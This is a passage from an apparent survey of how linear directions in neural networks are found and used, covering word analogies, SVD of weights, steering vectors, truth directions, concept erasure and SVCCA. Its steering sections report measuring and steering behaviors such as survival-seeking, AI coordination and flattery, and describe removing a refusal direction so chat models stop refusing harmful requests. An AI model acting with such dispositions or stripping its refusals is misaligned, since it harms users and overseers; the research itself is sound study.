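The model also explains why analogies about gender still work when researchers delete every co-occurrence of pairs like "king" and "queen" from the data. With d attributes there are 2ᵈ words and 4ᵈ cells in the table, and the deletion changes only 2ᵈ of those cells. "King" and "queen" still differ in how often they occur near every other word with a gender. Deleting such pairs from the Wikipedia counts barely lowered the accuracy. In simulations with 12 attributes, the analogies also held up under random noise and the removal of 85% of the words. With too many dimensions, though, the vectors begin to include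 the noise, and the analogies fail.

This model explains more than the other accounts do. It explains why principal components line up with attributes, why differences between words are parallel, and why each analogy needs a certain number of dimensions. But it assumes that attributes act independently without explaining why they should, and equal ratios follow directly from that assumption. The assumption is probably a poor one for many relations. Fournier and colleagues found regular differences for grammatical endings but hardly any for most relations of meaning. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out ambiguous words such as "bank" and attributes that form hierarchies.

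The same algebra applies to longer inputs. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) explains analogies between sequences by assuming that a network has a vector for each pair of item and position, and represents a sequence as the sum of these vectors. Then ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ equals ⟨2 5 7⟩, because the 3 in first place, the 1 in second place and the 0 in third place cancel. In networks trained on such sequences, the vector nearest to the result was the right one 99.2% of the time.

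### Learning one direction at a time

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli studied how a hidden layer acquires such directions during training, using deep linear networks. These networks multiply their input by a series of weight matrices, with no non-linear function in between. With a single hidden layer, the output is W₂W₁x. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but the effect of changing one matrix depends on the other, so its learning is non-linear.

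Suppose the network receives the name of one of four living things and has to output its properties. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Each also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has thorns. The correlation matrix between inputs and outputs is then the table of properties times a constant. SVD splits it into four modes, each linking a contrast between items to a pattern of properties.

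| Mode | Singular value | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.5 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.5 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.5 |

The times in the last column follow from a short calculation. If the weights start out aligned with the singular vectors, each mode develops on its own. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes this step as decoupling the weights into several one-dimensional systems. Let s be the mode's singular value and b its strength in each of the two weight matrices, so that its strength in the whole network is a = b². The squared error for this mode is ½(s − b²)², and gradient descent changes b at the rate b(s − b²). The strength of the mode therefore grows at the rate

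da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s. Later it levels off at s. Starting from a₀, it reaches half its final value after a time of about

ln(s/a₀) / 2s,

and the table uses a₀ = 0.001. Strong modes are learned first, and each rises quickly after a long period in which almost nothing happens. Without the hidden layer the rate would be s − a, and all the modes would reach half strength at the same moment.

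The network therefore learns broad distinctions before fine ones. When it has learned only the top two modes, it gives the canary and the salmon the same outputs, with "flies" and "swims" at one half each. At every stage, its outputs are roughly the best approximation to the table possible with the number of modes it has learned. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) says that SVD gives a nearly full description of how such networks learn hierarchical concepts. The hidden activations have the same structure, because each mode adds one direction to them. After centring, which removes what all four items share, PC1 separates animals from plants.

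The exact solution requires a squared error, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and small initial weights. The error measure strongly affects how the modes are learned. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a simplified language model learned all its modes at the same time when the squared errors were suitably weighted. Real language models train with cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct next word, so the linear theory doesn't directly apply to them.

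Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, extended the theory to vectors learned from real text. They replaced word2vec's objective with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products. With suitable weights on the word pairs, training then factorises a table with the entries

(pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) / ½(pᵢⱼ + pᵢpⱼ),

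where pᵢⱼ is the probability of words i and j occurring together. For a pair that occurs three times as often as chance predicts, the entry is 1, close to the PMI of log 3 = 1.1. For a pair that never occurs it is −2, where the PMI would be minus infinity.

Starting from very small random vectors, the model learns the eigenvectors of this table one after another. The variance along each principal direction takes a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/v₀) to reach that direction's eigenvalue λ, where v₀ is the initial variance. This is the same formula as for the linear network, apart from the unit of time. When Karkada and colleagues trained the model on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, its course of training and benchmark scores closely resembled those of word2vec. Each of the top directions represented a recognisable topic.

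Like Arora's model, this one uses a single vector per word. Allen and Hospedales's objection to that matters less here, because the theory only requires the eigenvalues it keeps to be positive, and Karkada and colleagues report that this condition is easy to satisfy in practice. Their exact solution is for an approximation to word2vec, so the evidence that word2vec itself learns this way is the close match in their experiments.

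### Reading weight matrices through the vocabulary

If training builds weight matrices out of meaningful modes, SVD of the finished weights might recover them without running the network on any input. It writes a weight matrix as a sum,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which each term projects the input on v, multiplies the result by σ and writes it along u. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector for every token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a singular vector lies in the same space as the residual stream, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix also gives a score for every token, and the tokens with the highest scores suggest what it represents.

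In 2022, researchers applied this method to the GPT-2 models. In one attention head near the end of GPT-2 medium, different singular vectors gave lists of words about recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head, one vector had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Random matrices gave no such lists of related words, and the weights of single units mostly gave mixtures of unrelated words.

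The researchers examined 40 singular vectors from each of the 24 matrices that feed the model's MLPs, the parts of its layers that process each token separately. They called a vector interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens shared a theme. The proportion of interpretable vectors rose with depth, and most vectors in the first few layers were not interpretable. The first singular vector usually listed only the most common or the rarest tokens. The method also failed on the matrices that determine which tokens an attention head attends to. These results depend on the researchers' judgment of what counts as a theme. Because the method translates every direction into output words, it could also miss a direction in an early layer that has a clear meaning but no direct effect on the next word.

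A further test was to delete single singular vectors from the weights. Without the fire vector, the model gave "fire" a much lower probability in a sentence that called for it, and deleting other vectors had less effect. So the fire vector does contribute to the output. But deleting one vector rarely changed what the model wrote, apparently because many layers do similar work.

Davis Brown, who had used SVD on the weights of image classifiers, also found the top singular direction less interpretable than the rest. In one network it tended to respond to something like fur, which occurs in many classes of image. This direction resembles the linear network's mode for what all items share, and the word-frequency components that Mu and Viswanath removed from word vectors.

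More recent work uses the singular vectors as parts of a mechanism. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits attention heads and MLPs into singular directions and reports that a single head can carry out several independent computations. One of its test tasks is indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes the SVD of MLP weights as a training-free alternative to sparse autoencoders.

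Most of this work looks at the largest singular values, but the smallest may matter too. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with random matrices, whose singular values follow a known distribution. Both the largest and smallest singular values of the trained weights deviated from that distribution. The corresponding singular vectors overlapped considerably with the principal components of the activations, which suggests that even the directions with the smallest singular values reflect something the model learned from its data.

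## Differences of mean activations

Averaging the differences between several pairs of word vectors works better than using a single pair. Researchers now use such averages to find directions for truth, refusal or flattery in language models and to change what the models write.

### A gender direction from ten pairs

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, wanted to measure and remove gender stereotypes in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They thought the difference between a single pair of words was too unreliable, since "man", for example, is also an exclamation and a verb. So they took ten pairs, including she and he, daughter and son, and Mary and John, and ran PCA on the ten difference vectors. The top component explained most of the variance, a far larger share than for ten random vectors, and they used it as the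 gender direction g.

Their method then changes the vectors in two steps. For every word whose definition doesn't involve gender, it removes the projection on g and restores the length to 1:

w ← (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖.

For pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", the method makes the two vectors equal except along the gender direction g, where they get opposite values. "Babysit" is then equally close to both. The method has to centre each pair along g first. "Male" and "female" both lay on the female side of zero, so without centring they would have ended up with the same vector.

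Before the change, 19% of the 150 best analogies for "she" and "he" struck most raters as stereotypes, such as nurse and surgeon. Afterwards the figure was 6%, and accuracy on the grammar analogies stayed at 57.0%.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias remained. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias in the original vectors, leaving out words gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm, given no labels, split these words into two groups that matched the original bias for 99.9% of the words before the change and 92.5% after it. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 98.25% accuracy before the change and 88.88% after it.

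Removing one direction hardly alters the similarities between ordinary words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Suppose typically female occupations score 1 on gender and 2 on caring, and typically male ones score −1 and −2. Setting gender to zero still leaves the two groups 4 apart on caring. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about such indirect bias, and attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. But they had no good way to check how much of this bias their method removed.

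### What the average contains

Averaging also made vector arithmetic work for images. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) describes networks that turn a list of random numbers into an image. Arithmetic on the lists for single images gave unstable results, but averaging the lists for three examples of each concept made the results consistent. A "turn" vector, computed from the averages for faces looking left and right, reliably rotated other faces. The same arithmetic on pixels produced blurred overlaps because the faces didn't line up.

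The usual estimator today is the difference of means,

w = mean(activations with the property) − mean(activations without it).

If the inputs come in pairs, w is also the average of the pair differences. Pairing doesn't change w, but it helps keep the two groups alike and shows how much the individual differences vary.

In the four-word example, the mean of woman and queen minus the mean of man and king is

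(−0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, −0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6),

which lies exactly along the gender axis. If we leave out queen, the female group consists only of woman, and the result is

(−2.2, −0.4) − (0.6, −0.8) = (−2.8, 0.4).

This is a step of 2 towards female and 2 away from royal, so it is as much about royalty as about gender.

The general rule is simple if the properties add up. Suppose each activation is a sum of directions fₖ, each multiplied by the input's score sₖ on one property. Then

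w = Σ (mean of sₖ with the property − mean of sₖ without it) fₖ.

The vector w contains every property whose average differs between the two groups. A property such as length or topic cancels out if its average is the same in both groups, even if its distribution differs. If two properties interact, so that being female changes an activation more for royal words than for others, the groups also need the same mixture of combinations of those properties. Massive activations, which ruin PCA, mostly cancel out when both groups contain the same token positions, because their values are nearly the same in every text.

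Averaging over more pairs reduces random error, but not an imbalance that all the pairs share. Suppose each pair's difference is the true difference plus a random error of the same length, at right angles to it. The direction from a single pair is then 45 degrees off. Averaging n independent pairs divides the typical error by √n, so the direction is about 30 degrees off with three pairs and about 6 degrees off with a hundred.

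### Four estimators on the same data

Several other methods also find a direction from two groups of activations, and they can give different results even on clean data. Suppose a layer with two units represents truth along t = (1, 0) and statement length along f = (0.6, 0.8), which isn't at right angles to t. True statements score 1 and false ones −1 on truth. Long statements score 2 and short ones −2 on length.

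| Statement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, long | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| True, short | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| False, long | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| False, short | −2.2 | −1.6 |

The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along t, but it is a poor classifier. Projecting onto t gives the value of unit 1, which is higher for the long false statement (0.2) than for the short true one (−0.2).

Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, finds the direction that best separates the groups. If a line can separate them, it converges to the direction with the widest gap between them. Here that direction is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to f, so projections onto it don't depend on length. Both true statements project to 0.8 and both false ones to −0.8, but the direction is 37 degrees away from t.

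Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use an example like this to argue that a probe's direction can be a poor estimate of the direction a network uses for a concept. They also improve the difference of means, w, as a classifier by multiplying it by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix within the groups. The result, Σ⁻¹w, is Fisher's linear discriminant from 1936. They prove that it has the same direction as logistic regression given unlimited data and equal covariance in both groups.

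The fourth estimator is PCA of the paired differences, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used. We must not centre the differences. In the four-word example, woman − man and queen − king are identical, so subtracting their mean would leave nothing. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead centred each pair, which leaves half the difference on one word and minus half on the other. The top component is then the direction in which the differences are largest, whether or not they agree in sign. This direction is t if we match each true statement with the false one of the same length, but if we use all four combinations of a true and a false statement, the differences in length dominate.

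| Estimator | Direction | Angle from t | Separates true from false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | No |
| PCA, pairs matched in length | (1, 0) | 0° | No |
| PCA, all four pairs | (0.78, 0.62) | 39° | No |
| Logistic regression | (0.8, −0.6) | 37° | Yes |
| Difference of means × inverse covariance | (0.8, −0.6) | 37° | Yes |

(The covariance within these two tiny groups has no inverse, so the last row uses the covariance of all four points, which leads to the same direction.)

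The difference of means is the better choice here for changing an activation. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of the long false statement gives (2.2, 1.6), which is exactly the activation of the long true one. The shortest step along the probe's direction that raises the probe's output from −0.8 to 0.8 is (1.28, −0.96). This step also changes the activation to represent a true statement, but it lowers the length score from 2 to 0.8. If the next layer computes truth by projecting onto t, this step changes the result by 1.28, while adding (2, 0) changes it by 2.

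*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) used PCA of paired differences to find directions for concepts such as honesty in language models. Only the choice of sign requires knowing which member of each pair has the property. In a comparison of several methods, linear probes predicted very well, but adding or removing their directions had little effect on the model. The difference of means did well at both prediction and changing the model. PCA predicted less accurately, but its directions still had clear effects. The table shows roughly the same pattern, so the cause may be similar, although probes can also use accidental features of their training data.

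### Steering with one pair of prompts

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between reading a representation and controlling a model with it. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) controlled a model using a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran both prompts through the model and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer, token by token. Then they multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at the start of another prompt. In their example, GPT-2 XL normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the love vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

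A vector for weddings made more than 90% of the model's texts contain words such as "bride" or "marriage", compared with about 2% normally. The vector worked best at layer 6 of 48. It also improved the model's predictions of real sentences about weddings without noticeably worsening its predictions of other sentences, so it did more than insert a few words.

The effects on standard tests were smaller. Turner and colleagues asked models to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Llama 3 8B turned negative reviews positive 41.7% of the time without steering and 66.9% with it. In the other direction, the rate rose from 13.8% to 26.8%. Steering also raised a measure of disfluency, from about 6 to 15 in the first case and from 6 to 9 in the second. Average toxicity on another test fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. The researchers had to search for a suitable layer, strength and pair of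 prompts, and they list vectors that failed. Each example they printed is the most convincing of three attempts.

With a single pair of prompts, accidental differences do not cancel. One of the wedding vectors came from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The second prompt is longer, so the first was padded with spaces. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda used a sparse autoencoder to split this vector into parts and found strong components for "space", unrelated to weddings. Removing two of them gave more wedding-related text for the same damage to the model's predictions, and the steered texts no longer contained stray double spaces.

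### Averages over hundreds of questions

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) used hundreds of pairs and made the two prompts in each pair much more alike. Both prompts contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters. In one question, the model is asked to consent to being changed, and it accepts with answer A or refuses with answer B. The researchers took the difference between the two prompts' activations at the answer letter and averaged these differences over all the questions for a behavior.

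The two prompts differ only in the answer letter, which is a possible confound. If A were always the agreeing answer, the mean difference would include the difference between A and B as well as agreement. In PCA plots, the activations always clustered by letter, and they began to cluster by behavior as well about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7B model, the clustering by behavior was absent at layer 9 and visible at layer 10. The researchers used these plots to judge whether a dataset was likely to give a useful vector.

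They then added or subtracted each vector at every token after the user's prompt. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching the behavior, on 50 new questions per behavior.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
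| Making up facts | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring short-term reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Flattering the user | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

On multiple-choice questions, six of the seven vectors worked in both directions, but adding the flattery vector slightly lowered flattery. When GPT-4 rated free-form answers from the 7B model, the flattery vector raised the score from 0.58 to 1.26, but the refusal vector made no difference (4.62 with and without it). A vector that works on multiple-choice questions therefore may not work on free-form answers, and vice versa.

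Steering also added to the effect of written instructions. Telling the model to accept correction raised its score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better instructions might have worked as well, and in AxBench, a later benchmark, prompting was more effective than the steering methods tested. With steering, accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.63 without it, but stronger vectors made the text worse.

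In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the process of building such vectors for character traits, including malice, flattery and a tendency to make up facts. Given a description of a trait, a language model writes questions, along with instructions that encourage or suppress the trait. The "persona vector" is the mean activation over answers that show the trait minus the mean over answers that don't, so it is the same kind of vector as Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis. The researchers used these vectors to track how further training changes a model. When training made a model more malicious or flattering, its activations usually shifted along the corresponding vector. They could reduce such changes by subtracting the vector after training, or by adding it during training and then removing it. If the added vector already supplies the trait, training doesn't need to change the weights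 as much in that direction.

### Truth directions

A direction for truth is hard to isolate because true sentences usually contain closely associated words, such as "Beijing" and "China" in "The city of Beijing is in China." Marks and Tegmark therefore also used negated sentences. "The city of Beijing is not in China" contains the same associated words but is false. In their data, the truth of sentences without negation had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability Llama 2 70B assigned to them, but for negated sentences the correlation was −0.63. A mean difference over both kinds of sentence should contain much less of this association.

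Their statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers were all simple and uncontroversial. They first looked for where the model stores the truth of a statement. They gave it two examples labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a false sentence about Chicago, and replaced the false sentence's activations one at a time with those from a true sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence, including its full stop, changed the answer, and this is where they computed their directions.

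In PCA plots, true and false statements separated clearly within each dataset, but not always in the same direction. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so a direction that marked truth for one would mark falsehood for the other. In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction. *The Geometry of Truth* suggests that smaller models represent narrower properties and that larger ones develop a more general notion of truth.

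To test whether the directions influence the model's answers, Marks and Tegmark added them to activations for statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and asked whether the statement was true. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Their score for making false statements look true is

(D for false statements after the change − D for false statements before) / (D for true statements − D for false statements before).

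A score of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones. None of the directions in the table came from the Spanish statements.

| Source of the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
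| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The difference of means scores highest in every row, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. If we include the opposite experiment, which makes true statements look false, the difference of means was the strongest method in 14 of the 16 comparisons for directions computed from true and false statements. Both exceptions were in the 70B model, where logistic regression scored 0.99 and 1.00 and the difference of means scored 0.89 and 0.95.

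The size of the advantage depends partly on how far each method moves the activations. Marks and Tegmark scaled every direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it moved the average false statement to the average true one. The difference of means therefore moves activations the full distance between the two averages, while any other direction moves them only by the projection of that difference onto it, which is half as long if the two directions are 60 degrees apart. Comparing steps of equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from the direction itself.

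Balancing the data didn't always help. Adding negations improved the directions from the cities data, as expected. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model it reduced the effect of the mean difference from 0.71 to 0.26, for reasons that are unclear.

The directions in the last row come from meaningless or unlabeled text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, with no contrast between true and false statements. As classifiers of truth, they did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet the mean-difference direction changed the model's answers almost as much as the truth directions did. This may be because true Spanish translations are also much more probable than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95. The experiment therefore can't fully separate truth from plausibility. Because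 it used only uncontroversial statements, it also can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose one way that a model trained only to predict text could come to represent truth. In their account, true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so the accuracy of the text so far helps to predict what comes next. They trained a transformer with a single layer on artificial data with this pattern. It quickly memorised individual facts, and much later began to separate true from false statements along a linear direction, which lowered its prediction error. They report evidence for the same sequence in larger trained models.

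### Removing a property completely

If the groups with and without a property have the same mean activation, the property is hidden from every linear classifier. By the usual convex measures of error, such as that of logistic regression, no linear classifier can then do better than one that ignores the activations and always gives the same answer. This is because a linear classifier's average output for a group is its output for the group's mean, and its average error on the group is at least as large as its error at that mean.

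So making the means equal is enough, and we can do this by removing each activation's projection on w. In the occupations example, w is (2, 4) on gender and caring. Removing this direction moves both groups to zero, whereas removing gender alone left them 4 apart. It also removes all information about caring, which is unavoidable because caring and gender always occur together in this data.

In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues worked out how to do this while changing the activations as little as possible, a method they called LEACE. For two groups, with Σ now the covariance of all the activations and μ their mean, the formula is

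x ← x − w · [wᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [wᵀΣ⁻¹w].

The method uses the corrected classifier Σ⁻¹w to measure how much of the property an activation contains, but changes the activation along the plain difference w. In the example with true and false statements, both long statements become (1.2, 1.6) and both short ones (−1.2, −1.6), which removes the difference between true and false statements without changing the difference between long and short ones. Setting unit 1 to zero would also remove the information about truth, but the average squared change would be 2.44 instead of 1, and the activations would lose part of their information about length.

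This guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to compute w. Two groups with the same mean can still differ in their spread, or in a pattern such as "exclusive or", and a non-linear classifier like the one Gonen and Goldberg used could detect these differences. Later layers of the network are non-linear too, so they might also recover the property.

### Predicting, steering and using

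A direction predicts a property if projections onto it separate inputs that have the property from inputs that don't. It steers if adding it to the activations changes the output as intended. The strongest claim is that the model itself uses the direction, meaning that its normal behavior depends on where activations lie along it. A direction can predict well but steer poorly, as the 13B model's logistic regression probes did in the experiments on truth. In the same model, the directions from likely and unlikely text steered well but predicted poorly.

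Steering along a direction shows that later layers respond to it. Turner and colleagues argue that steering also shows that models use feature-related information, at least in the contexts they examined. But suppose a later unit switches on only when the projection on some direction exceeds 10, and that on ordinary text the projection stays between −1 and 1. Adding 20 along this direction would switch the unit on and might change the output dramatically, even though the unit stays off on ordinary text.

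Experiments give better evidence that a model uses a direction when they keep activations within their normal range or remove the direction. Marks and Tegmark moved activations by no more than the distance between the average false and the average true statement, so their result is stronger than one that needs a large multiplier. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it from the activations made them largely stop refusing harmful ones. This is good evidence that these models normally depend on the direction to refuse. However, a model may use a direction even if removing it has no effect, because other layers can perform a similar function. This seemed to happen when researchers deleted single singular vectors from GPT-2.

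Joschka Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that steering vectors built from seven types of prompt all had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. No type of prompt was clearly best, and different types often produced vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behavior. Steering worked better when the individual pair differences had a high cosine similarity with each other. This similarity, which Fournier and colleagues called offset concentration in word vectors, can be computed without any steering. A low value suggests that the behavior may have no single direction, even though a mean difference can be computed for any two groups of activations.

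## Comparing layers and networks with SVCCA

A refusal or truth direction is a list of numbers, one for each unit of one layer in one model. The same list is meaningless in another model, even one with the same design and training data. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and different seeds usually lead to different units.

Researchers therefore need a way to compare layers that doesn't match units by position. In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell measured the distance between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs in each network, then correlated one network's distances with the other's. In 2015 Yixuan Li and colleagues correlated the units of one image classifier with those of another and searched for the pairing with the highest total correlation. They found close partners for only some of the units. A one-to-one pairing can't find a match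 when one network uses several units to represent what another represents with a single unit.

### A layer as a subspace

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit by the list of values it outputs over a dataset. This list is a column of the activation matrix, in which each row is the activation vector for one input. With m inputs, each unit is a point in m-dimensional space. A layer is the subspace spanned by its units, which contains every list that a weighted sum of the units can produce. Two layers evaluated on the same inputs are therefore subspaces of the same space, even if they come from different networks and have different numbers of units.

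CCA measures how well two such subspaces line up. Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of the two layers, C₁ and C₂ their covariance matrices, and C₁₂ the matrix of covariances between the units of X and those of Y. CCA looks for weights a and b that maximise the correlation between the weighted sums Xa and Yb:

ρ = aᵀC₁₂b / √(aᵀC₁a · bᵀC₂b).

The next pair of weighted sums has the highest correlation possible among sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until the smaller layer has no directions left. A single SVD finds all the pairs at once. The correlations are the singular values of

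C₁^(−½) C₁₂ C₂^(−½).

The two outer factors rescale each layer so that its variance is 1 in every direction. CCA therefore gives the same correlations after any invertible linear transformation of either layer, including one that shrinks a high-variance direction to low variance.

SVCCA puts a step before this. It first applies SVD to each layer and keeps only the strongest directions, enough to account for 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on what is left and averages the correlations:

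score = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c) / c,

where c is the number of directions in the smaller of the two reduced layers.

Raghu and colleagues use an example to explain why CCA isn't enough. Layer A has 50 dimensions, and layers B and C each have 200. In both B and C, 50 dimensions match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B but contain other useful information in C. CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 between A and each of the other layers, so the average is 1 in both cases, although A has everything useful in B but only a quarter of what is useful in C. If the noise has little variance, SVD keeps 50 directions of B and 200 of C. The score is still 1 for both, so only the number of directions kept separates the two cases, and it is worth reporting with the score.

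The SVD step does change the score when both layers contain noise. Suppose layer D has the same 50 useful dimensions as B and 150 dimensions of noise unrelated to B's. With enough inputs, CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 and 150 close to 0, which average about 0.25. Removing the noise from both layers raises the score to 1.

How much noise SVD removes depends on whether the 99% threshold applies to the variance or to the singular values. Raghu and colleagues refer to variance in their main text, but the formula in their appendix adds up the singular values, whose squares are proportional to variance. Suppose the 50 useful directions have singular values of 1 and the 150 noise directions have singular values of 0.05. The squares add up to 50.375, and the useful directions account for more than 99% of that. The singular values add up to 57.5, and the useful directions account for only 87% of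 that. Reaching 99% of the singular values requires keeping 139 noise directions as well, so the score for B and D is 50/189, or 0.26, instead of 1.

Applying SVCCA to image networks takes an extra step because their layers are so large. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image, so 64 filters at 32 × 32 positions give 65,536 units and a covariance matrix with more than 4 billion entries. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image, and the filters wrap around at the image's edges, the covariance between two positions depends only on the offset between them. The table of similarities between months had the same property, and its eigenvectors were waves. Raghu and colleagues prove that a Fourier transform, which rewrites each filter's outputs as a sum of waves, splits the covariance matrix into separate blocks. In this example there are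 1,024 blocks of 64 × 64, or about 4 million entries in total.

### Few directions, learned from the bottom up

Raghu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained two networks from different seeds, applied SVCCA to the same layer in both, and projected the layer's output onto the directions that SVCCA ranked highest. With 25 directions and no retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512 units of the layer. Reaching the same accuracy with individual units required far more than 25, whether they were chosen at random or for being the most active. The useful directions were also spread across units, since keeping the 100 units most important to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than the 20 directions themselves.

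This is an intervention, so it shows that the network can classify images using only a small part of the layer. It doesn't show that comparing two networks was needed to find that part, because both baselines used single units. The top 25 principal components of one network might have worked equally well.

The researchers then compared every layer at each stage of training with every layer of the finished network. Apart from the very top layers, the lower layers, closest to the input, reached their final form first. This order is partly to be expected, because each layer computes its activations from the layer below and will usually keep changing as long as that layer does.

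The order in which layers settle during training suggested a method called freeze training. In a network with ten layers, the weights of the first layer stop changing after a tenth of the training time, those of the second after two tenths, and so on, so the later stages need less computation. In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, freeze training also slightly improved accuracy on new images, averaged over ten runs.

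Neither result shows what any direction represents. Two layers with a score of 0.9 contain much the same information, up to a linear transformation, but that information could be about edges, colors or dog breeds. To learn what a layer represents, a researcher has to compare it with something whose meaning is known. Raghu and colleagues did this with a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. They correlated its layers with its final scores for five classes: fire truck and four breeds of dog. The correlation rose earlier in the network for fire truck than for the dogs. Across layers, the correlations for two similar terrier breeds were nearly equal, as were those for the husky and the Eskimo dog.

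When one side of the comparison is a single column of scores, CCA is the same as linear regression. It finds the weighted sum of units that best predicts those scores. This experiment is therefore effectively a linear probe that predicts the network's own output instead of labels.

In 2019 Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez used a similar approach to follow what a language model learns. They compared its layers throughout training with those of networks trained for known tasks, such as labeling parts of speech or identifying a text's topic. The model learned parts of speech earlier than topics. Its recurrent layers became more similar to those of a part-of-speech tagger, while its layer of word vectors became less similar. Unlike probing, this method needs no labeled data for the language model itself. However, a tagger's hidden layer also represents other things, such as which words usually occur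 together, so similarity to a tagger is only indirect evidence about parts of speech.

### Weighting the correlations

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that the plain average rests on a poor assumption, that every direction is equally important. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and many of the correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They then took the 100 directions that had settled most by halfway through training and the 100 that had settled least. The most settled directions remained stable, while the least settled soon became uncorrelated with the layer at other times. They concluded that the least settled directions were probably noise that the network didn't need.

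They therefore weight each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for. If hᵢ is the list of values along the ith CCA direction, scaled to length 1, and zⱼ is the list for unit j, then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · zⱼ|, and weighted score = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ.

For layers B and D, the plain average without any SVD was 0.25. If every direction coincides with one unit, the weighted score is 50/57.5, or 0.87. The weighted score requires no threshold, but swapping the two layers can change it, because the weights come from only one of them.

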